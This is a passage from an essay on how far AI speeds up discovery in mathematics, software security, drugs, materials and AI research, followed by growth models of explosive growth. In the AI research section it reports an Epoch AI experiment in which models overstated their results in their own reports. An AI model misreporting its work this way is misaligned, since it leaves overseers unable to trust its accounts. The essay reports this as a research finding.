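The largest recent result also combines existing parts. On December 4, 2026, OpenAI released six papers in which an internal model disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture states that any smooth four-dimensional space that can be matched point by point to an ordinary four-dimensional sphere without tearing can also be matched to it smoothly. One "exotic" sphere, for which no smooth match exists, is enough to refute it.

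OpenAI has a Lean proof that such a sphere exists. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the proof does not cover the papers' further results, including the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres, so specialists have to check those. One of the papers reaches the main result by another route, using a tool that Kim Morrison developed with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison notes that this route has no Lean proof yet. Morrison has published an outline of one so that other people can use their own AI systems to work on the missing parts.

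Even when AI supplies the main ideas, people may still have plenty to do. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), which solves a decades-old problem about finding the links with the lowest total weight that connect all the points of a network. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that an OpenAI model generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

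The result also shows why the number of solved problems is a poor measure of productivity. The best earlier method took time proportional to n × α(n), where n is the size of the network and α(n) is a function that stays below five for any network that could physically exist. Removing the factor α(n) is a major theoretical advance, but it can hardly speed up real programs.

When attempts take little effort, duplication can also increase. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a question about which quantities can be computed with a small number of additions and multiplications. Aaronson thinks the two proofs use similar techniques. Rival claims to the same invention had almost vanished from the patent records, but a few companies with similar models may duplicate each other's results more often, which would lower the exponent λ in the research equation.

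The mathematician Terence Tao worries instead about the fields themselves. In posts quoted by Quanta Magazine, he argues that solving open problems in bulk with AI leaves whole fields less fertile, because people who solve a problem in the traditional way produce much related work along the way. In terms of the combination models, a solution that nobody understands adds little to the stock of parts that people can use. AI systems might still build on it, in which case further discovery would suffer less than human understanding.

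### Software, where somebody has to make the repair

Language models have become much better at finding security flaws in software, though finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. On one academic test, they found under 20% of the flaws at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to look for such flaws in widely used software.

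Over six months, Anthropic's models found more than 29,000 candidate flaws, almost five times the roughly 6,000 its staff managed to review. At that rate of about 1,000 reviews a month, clearing the backlog alone would take nearly two years. Anthropic names human validation as the bottleneck.

Repairs came even more slowly. In early September, Anthropic had recorded 26,153 findings and 202 fixes, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), written for the security firm VulnCheck. By November 2, the totals had reached 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Each week added about 1,500 findings and two fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), an account of VulnCheck's review, notes that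 Anthropic had reported another 4,866 flaws to the programs' maintainers.

Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the roughly 5,100 flaws reported to them. Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives a repair rate of 0.6%, which is misleading because it counts flaws that nobody had told them about. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), which compared VulnCheck's review with Anthropic's own figures, adds that only the open-source part of the project is visible from outside. The count therefore leaves out repairs that companies such as Microsoft make quietly in their own products.

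Newer figures look better. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that by the end of November, maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, or about 12%. The total number of flaws had hardly changed during the month, so either maintainers were catching up or Anthropic was recording fixes sooner.

The 18,000 issues in the title were in Anthropic's own systems and may have been easier to fix than flaws in other people's programs, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that writing a patch is often the smaller part of the work. An outside maintainer, often a volunteer, first has to read an unexpected report and decide whether to believe it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received from Anthropic's scanner.

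### Drugs and materials

In medicine, AI has improved the choice of drug candidates but has not shortened the trials. On September 9, 2026, Insilico Medicine treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. AI helped choose both the protein the drug blocks and the drug molecule itself. In its announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug developed with generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

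Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from choosing the protein to selecting the molecule. The drug's first clinical trial began in early 2022, and if the drug is approved, clinical testing will have lasted around eight years by then. Patients would still have to wait for that testing even if AI had found the molecule in a day.

AI could also save time by raising the share of drugs that succeed. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered drugs passed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. Only about 40% passed Phase 2, which tests whether the drug works. That is close to the usual rate, though the figure is based on very few drugs. So far, AI seems better at designing molecules with suitable chemical properties than at predicting which ones will cure a disease.

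For new materials, testing lags even further behind prediction. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google DeepMind system that predicted about 380,000 new stable crystals. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of these, or about one in 500.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, was an attempt to close this gap. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that the lab had made 41 of 58 predicted compounds in 17 days. Its robots mixed and heated powders and took X-ray measurements, and software identified what they had made.

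Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) then examined each product in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none was a new material. The predictions gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real crystals similar elements often share positions at random. Many products were probably known materials with this kind of disorder, which the software could not reliably distinguish from the predicted ordered ones using X-ray data. The A-Lab had sped up the physical test, but people still had to judge the result. Even if a new crystal were correctly identified, someone would still have to find a use for it.

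### AI research itself

Testing an idea in AI research is much faster than testing a drug. Researchers train a model and score it, which may take hours for a small experiment, though a large one can use a lot of expensive computing. Of the fields that improve AI, AI research seems the most likely to be sped up by AI.

*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own account, its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact share is uncertain, but the increase is hard to doubt.

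Google DeepMind reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called the use of AI to build better AI a major factor in its recent gains. The two statements may refer to different periods or different measures of progress. Writing code is only one part of research, and more of the code may be routine, so a 45-fold increase in code does not imply an equal increase in progress.

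A measure of results is therefore more useful. One such measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. OpenAI published its record of this loss in November 2026. The research organization METR used these data to calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The usual relationship between computing power and loss would suggest a slowdown instead.

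This is the clearest sign of acceleration in any field that researchers have measured consistently for several years. But it cannot show how much of the acceleration came from AI, since OpenAI's researchers and computing power contributed too. It also covers only one company, which measured loss on its own code.

AI has done less well in direct tests of whether it can come up with new research ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but their attempts did not test invention because the models had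 already been exposed to the human method.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that people had answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate reliably how often such work would fail, but the results match Epoch AI's finding that current models are better at running experiments than at interpreting them.

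In the growth models' terms, AI has so far acted more like a large supply of extra engineers than a much better guide to new ideas. Both would speed up research, but extra engineers help only as long as someone gives them good ideas to work on and checks the results.

### When checking is the scarce step

Once AI produces more candidates than reviewers can check, further candidates don't increase the number of good results confirmed, just as a longer list of recipes did not help Romer's imaginary laboratories. The number confirmed in a year is then p × V, where V is the number of candidates reviewers can check in a year and p is the share of those that are good.

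AI can still help by raising p, but p cannot exceed one. The maintainers of curl accepted 15 of 34 reports, or 44%, so raising p to one would give them 2.3 times as many confirmed flaws for the same number of reviews. V has no such ceiling, which explains much of the difference between mathematics and the other fields. A company can check twice as many Lean proofs by buying more computers, but a maintainer has limited time to review reports.

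Automatic checks are unreliable when the standard they apply is flawed. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports that physicists reviewed AI answers that six common tests had marked wrong. They found that most of these answers had been marked wrong because of faults in the questions, the official answers or the grading. After the physicists repaired or removed flawed questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on one test and from 61.0% to 87.2% on another. These questions each had a single checkable answer. Judging experiments and new theories takes more of an expert's time because they have no answer key.

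The ease of checking also affects which achievements become visible. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, but only those whose solutions a program can verify. This restriction is sensible for a test that has to run on many models, but it means that the best-documented progress comes from problems whose solutions were already the easiest to test. People should be careful about assuming similar progress in biology or engineering.

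AI could take over more of the reviewing. In mathematics it already writes the formal proofs, which is safe because a separate program checks every step. Elsewhere, a model that reviews another model's work may miss the same errors, and the overstated reports in Epoch AI's experiment show why a model's own account of its results is not enough to rely on. Software is in between, since running a program can show that a flaw is real but not whether it matters to anyone.

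The table sets out the five limits with the evidence for each.

| Limit | What AI does to it | Best evidence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low success rates | Improves the choice of what to try | Most AI-designed drugs pass Phase 1 (Jayatunga and colleagues) | About 60% still fail in Phase 2 |
| Cost of testing | Removes most of it where a computer can check the result | Lean proofs of major theorems, including the existence of an exotic four-dimensional sphere | Clinical trials, laboratory work, human review and repairs |
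| Better ideas become harder to find | Finds combinations that specialists had overlooked | A geometry problem solved with number theory (The Decoder) | No sign yet that large improvements have become more common across fields |
| Obsolescence | May bring older methods back into use | The same geometry problem, a single case | Nobody has measured whether technologies now age more slowly |
| Number of researchers | Does much of the engineering and some of the research | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, by the company's estimate | Inventing new methods and judging results (Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues) |

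## Whether lifting these limits would make growth explode

Higher incomes no longer lead to larger populations, but they can pay for more computers. If AI can replace human researchers, better technology will again lead to more research, as it did when better ploughs produced enough food to support more people, and therefore more inventors.

In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy imagines an economy in which each step in technology takes twice as much research as the last. If the number of human inventors doubles every century, every step takes a century. If robots do the inventing instead, and each step allows the economy to build ten times as many of them, the next step takes 20 years, the one after that four, and the third less than one. If each step allowed fewer than twice as many robots, the steps would take longer and longer. Growth therefore accelerates only if the number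 of AI researchers rises faster than research gets harder, and the rival explanations disagree about how fast research gets harder.

### AI researchers bought with output

Suppose that population is constant, output is proportional to productivity, Z, and a fixed share of output pays for AI researchers at a constant price. Research effort, R, is then proportional to Z.

In Weitzman's model, output already pays for the tests, so AI affects growth only by changing their cost. Halving the cost of a useful idea raises growth from 2% to 4%, where it stays. (In Tsur and Zemel's version, where capital also has to keep up, growth rises to about 3.5%.) If the cost instead keeps falling by 2% a year, growth doubles every 35 years and reaches 8% after 70.

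In Kortum's model, the best quality after K draws is Z = K^(1/β). The number of new draws per year is now proportional to Z, so

dK/dt = aK^(1/β),

where a is a constant. Growth explodes if β is below 1 and fades if β is above 1. With β = 0.5 and growth of 2% at the start, productivity reaches infinity after 100 years. Estimates for single technologies lie on both sides of the threshold, at about 0.2 for computer chips and between 3 and 5 for crop yields.

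In Jones's recipes model, quality is proportional to N^(1/β), where N is the number of ingredients. Putting this into the research equation, dN/dt = αR^λ N^φ, gives

dN/dt ∝ N^(λ/β+φ).

Growth explodes if λ/β + φ > 1. If the equation applies directly to productivity, as in Jones's estimate from US data, the condition becomes λ + φ > 1.

Explosive growth is less likely if quality has a thin tail and every test costs money. With an exponential tail and θ = 1, doubling the best quality from 10 to 20 takes about 22,000 times as many tests, but an economy that is twice as productive can afford only twice as many AI researchers.

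With fast ageing, the capped number of usable pairs determines the rate of invention, so the total number of inventions still grows linearly. AI could raise that rate once by working through the pairs faster. If the number of AI researchers determined the rate instead, invention could keep accelerating despite the ageing.

The table shows growth a century after the switch to AI researchers, starting from 2%.

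| Model | Growth explodes if | Example | Growth after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weitzman | the cost of an idea keeps falling | cost halves once | 4% |
| Kortum | β is below 1 | β = 2 | 0.7% |
| Jones's recipes | λ/β + φ is above 1 | λ = 0.75, β = 1.5, φ = 0 | 0.8% |
| Research equation for US productivity | λ + φ is above 1 | λ = 1, φ = −2 | 0.4% |
| Thin tail, every test paid for | never | exponential tail, quality of 10 at the start | 0.08% |
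| Fast ageing | never, while usable pairs set the pace | constant number of inventions a year | 0.7% (number of inventions) |

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that AI could also raise the parameters φ, as in the model of Agrawal and colleagues, and λ, by directing research better. In the recipes example, raising φ from 0 to 0.75 would be enough for an explosion, and the model would reach infinity after about 133 years. The estimate for the whole US economy is much further from the threshold, because φ would have to rise from −2 to above zero.

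Even without an explosion, cheap AI researchers could cause a large burst of growth. If research effort suddenly rose tenfold in the US example, the economy would make a century's progress in a decade, with growth jumping from 2% to 20% and then falling to 4% within those ten years.

### When machines do all the work

So far, we have assumed that AI replaces researchers but not the people who produce everything else. If machines can do all the work, including building more machines, output is proportional to Z × M, where M is the number of machines.

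Suppose the economy invests 20% of its output, has machines worth two and a half years of output, and loses 5% of them to wear each year. The number of machines then grows by 0.20/2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year, even if technology doesn't improve. If the level of technology, Z, doubles, every machine produces twice as much and growth rises to 11% a year. Each improvement in technology therefore raises the growth rate permanently.

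Research effort now grows with the number of machines as well as with productivity. In Kortum's model with β = 2, research growing by 3% a year raises productivity by 1.5% a year, which makes machines multiply faster. Growth explodes whatever the value of β. It also accelerates with an exponential tail and costly tests, because even small quality gains accumulate and speed up machine production.

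In a review of growth theory, the economists Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

Some inputs would remain scarce. Conversable Economist points out that AI cannot create land or natural resources. Suppose such inputs earn a share f of income and other inputs can replace them fairly easily. Once the stock of machines has adjusted, output is proportional to Z^(1/f), and in Kortum's model growth explodes if

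β < 1/f.

If land and resources earn a tenth of income, the threshold is 10, well above the estimates for crop yields. Today the main input that investment cannot multiply is people, who earn about two thirds of income, so the threshold is 1.5. Jones's estimate for the US economy corresponds to a β of 3, so growth would explode only once inputs that investment cannot multiply earned less than a third of income. But this condition depends on how easily machines can replace those inputs.

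### When some tasks still need people

Clancy uses a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones to explain what happens when machines cannot replace people completely. In the model, research consists of many tasks, all essential. Each year machines take over 2.3% of the tasks that people still do, and the population grows by 0.7%. People move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, so the labor available for each remaining task grows by 3% a year and doubles in 23 years. Each step in technology then takes 23 years, compared with a century without automation.

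Automation makes growth faster, but growth doesn't accelerate, whether machines do 1% of the tasks or 99%. The growth rate depends on how fast people hand over the remaining tasks, and growth explodes only when machines do all of them.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, extend this idea to production and research together and fit their model to US data. If Yᵢ is the amount of task i, total output is

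Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is a weak link, meaning that output could not exceed the amount of that task even if all the others were unlimited.

If machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, output would rise by a factor of

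(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so with σ = 0.5, an infinite amount of it would raise output by only about 2%. The table shows how strongly this result depends on σ.

| Share of the economy automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| One third (half of all labor) | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

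The second row is a rough stand-in for all cognitive work. It assumes everything else stays the same, so people replaced by machines produce nothing afterwards. If they moved into the remaining jobs and were equally good at them, output with σ = 0.3 would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. The formula also leaves out any new ideas that unlimited software or thinking might produce.

Computers provide some evidence for a low σ. Although computing power has multiplied since 2000, the share of business income that pays for computers has fallen from 4.3% to 3.0%. If σ were above 1, that share should have risen. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, partly because most studies find that capital and labor are hard to substitute for each other.

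### How close the weak-link model is to an explosion

In the full model, output funds research, and better ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people. Machines therefore take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did a third of business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti calculate that without this automation after 1950, productivity growth would have been 87% lower, because better machines would have helped with only a fixed set of tasks.

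Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number called Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. If people never completely stop working but do an ever smaller share of tasks, it is roughly

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ))/g,

where h is the yearly improvement in people's own work, x the automation rate and g the growth of total output. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If it is below 1, growth settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth.

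Jones and Tonetti use h = 0.5%, g = 3%, n = 1% and the research parameters λ = 1 and φ = −2. Their exact formula gives Φ = 0.95 for the business sector as a whole. Long-run growth is then 19% a year, but the economy takes more than a century to reach that rate. If machines everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, Φ would be 2.06 and growth would explode.

With the rough formula and σ = 0.3, growth explodes if the automation rate is above 1.75% a year, just above the estimated 1.7%. That estimate comes from asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. If the true rate were half as high, Φ would be about 0.57 and long-run growth only 1.3%. With σ = 0.5 and the original automation rate, Φ would be 1.3 and growth would explode. The data are too imprecise to show which side of the threshold the US economy is on.

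The model's forecast for 2060 has been much more stable across versions than its long-run result. In Jones's slides from May 2026, growth rises from 2% to about 3% late in this century if AI continues past trends. Income per person is then 4% higher in 2040 and 15% higher in 2060 than it would be with steady 2% growth. The gain by 2060 was 19% in the January version of Jones and Tonetti's paper and 13% in the March version. In the January version, growth could eventually explode even if AI continued past trends, but in the March version it explodes in that case only if machines take over every task.

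In the fast scenario, machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry. Growth is 4.7% in 2020, 7.3% by 2030 and 13% by 2040, when income is 3.2 times what it would have been with steady growth. The starting rate is more than twice the long-run rate, so the scenario's dates are not a realistic forecast. The scenario mainly shows that an explosion could take about 40 years even with very rapid automation.

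If people always had to do a few essential tasks, growth would eventually fall to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. But in the slow scenario, this case looks almost the same as complete automation for the next 75 years. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, describes the delay as time to deal with inequality and the risks of AI.

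### When machines take over the last tasks

The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because general-purpose robots could arrive around 2030. Jones and Tonetti think people will still be needed for several decades to calm a patient with dementia at night, rewire an old building or run a kindergarten class. The blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks matter for growth.

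The view that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labor is only partly right, because energy and materials can also be weak links. But an economy can build more power stations in a few years, while its supply of workers grows slowly.

In the weak-link model, if capital's share of income stays stable, income per person grows by about 0.5% + 1.43x a year, where x is the percentage of remaining tasks automated each year. Growth of 30% would therefore require machines to take over about a fifth of the remaining tasks every year, twelve times the estimated past rate. That rate of automation could be a cautious forecast if robots can do nearly every job by 2030, but it is far too high if they still struggle with old wiring and confused patients.

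The blogger is right that we can learn little about modern AI from Jones and Tonetti's data, since they end between 2017 and 2023. The blogger's argument is weakest where it moves from computer work to physical work. It cites METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete is growing rapidly, and assumes that robots will follow a similar path. Jones points out that self-driving cars completed a desert race in 2005 and have taken more than 20 years to develop since then.

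Coey makes the related criticism that in Jones and Tonetti's model the same stock of ideas improves machines at every task, although companies have the strongest incentive to improve whatever is holding them back. If researchers could concentrate on the weak links, automation would speed up. But companies had the same incentive in the past, so the measured automation rate already includes some of this effect. Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers whose numbers can grow quickly. In the existing model they count as machines, so they would change the result only if they could do tasks that earlier machines could not, or multiplied much faster.

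Some forecasts are far lower than either of Jones's scenarios. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) estimates that generative AI will raise US output by only 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. Arnon considers 40% of the economy substantially exposed to generative AI, but expects the boost to growth to fade after the early 2030s. The projected effect is close to that of a one-time fall in costs, without the feedback through research that makes growth accelerate in the other models.

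### A faster loop inside AI research

Coey also objects that a single stock of ideas can't represent AI improving itself. That feedback loop could be much faster than one that runs through the whole economy, because better software can make existing computers more useful without anyone building new ones.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. Progress accelerates without more people or computers if

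e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1.

Here e₁ is the direct effect of past progress on new discoveries, e₂ is the effect of better algorithms on AI, and e₃ is the effect of better AI on the speed of discovery. Each is the percentage change that follows from a 1% improvement. For example, if e₁ is 0.4 and e₂ is 0.5, e₃ has to be above 1.2. Automating AI research is therefore not enough by itself if new discoveries get harder quickly.

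Cunningham and colleagues compare this condition with actual progress using Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. They estimate that for the condition to hold, each additional point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. By this estimate, the loop could not yet sustain an acceleration in September 2026, though it was getting stronger. Companies publish little of the data needed for a precise answer, such as how much computing they use to run AI researchers.

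Even a strong loop could produce only a temporary burst. Suppose that half the computing needed to train a model goes to a process AI can improve and half to one it cannot. If AI eliminated the computing needed for the first process, training would still need half as much computing as before, and improvements to the first process could reduce it no further. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also names computing power for experiments and training data as possible limits.

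Adding more AI systems to do research might not help if none of them is good enough. In a simple model, enough computing power can make up for any lack of ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this would mean enough first-year students could outperform Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. Its own model therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how efficiently it does them.

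Several loops can explode together even if none would alone. Suppose that software progress has an exponent of 0.9 on itself, chip progress has an exponent of 0.5 on itself, and each raises the other with an exponent of 0.3. Each would fade alone, but together they accelerate because their combined exponent is 1.06. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration alone, the loop through better chip designs about 65%, and the loop through larger-scale chip production about 80%. These probabilities are judgments, and the two chip loops also depend on factories.

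In one simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), growth becomes infinite within six years when AI takes over all software research and just 5% of work in other sectors. This happens because better technology in one field helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. Weak links don't prevent the explosion if machines take over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

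The six-year figure comes from recent trends in AI progress, whereas Jones and Tonetti's figure of decades comes from how machines have spread through the economy since 1950. Software can change faster than factories, so part of the disagreement is about which trend the rest of the economy will follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become extremely good at optimizing algorithms without improving as much at more valuable work. AI research could then accelerate sharply while total output barely changed.

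### Whether AI can make tests cheaper

Progress outside software also depends on whether simulations and automated laboratories can replace slow physical tests. Benjamin Jones (2025) finds that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks AI does, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold the field back. The same AI system could therefore have very different effects on cancer treatment and software design.

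In Weitzman's model, the cost of the remaining physical tests limits growth. Suppose simulations and robots make nine tenths of the cost of testing fall by 10% a year, while the last tenth stays constant. If output remains proportional to the number of ideas, growth rises from 2% to about 5% after ten years and 14% after thirty, and eventually approaches 20%. At that rate, income would double in less than four years, although this isn't an explosion in the mathematical sense. If only half the cost fell, growth would never rise above 4%.

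Simulations can replace more physical testing when researchers already understand the process well. An engineer can test the airflow around a wing on a computer because the relevant physical laws are known. Nobody has a model of the human body good enough to show whether a new drug will prevent heart attacks. Building one would take data from many patients, so years of slow tests might be needed before AI could replace them.
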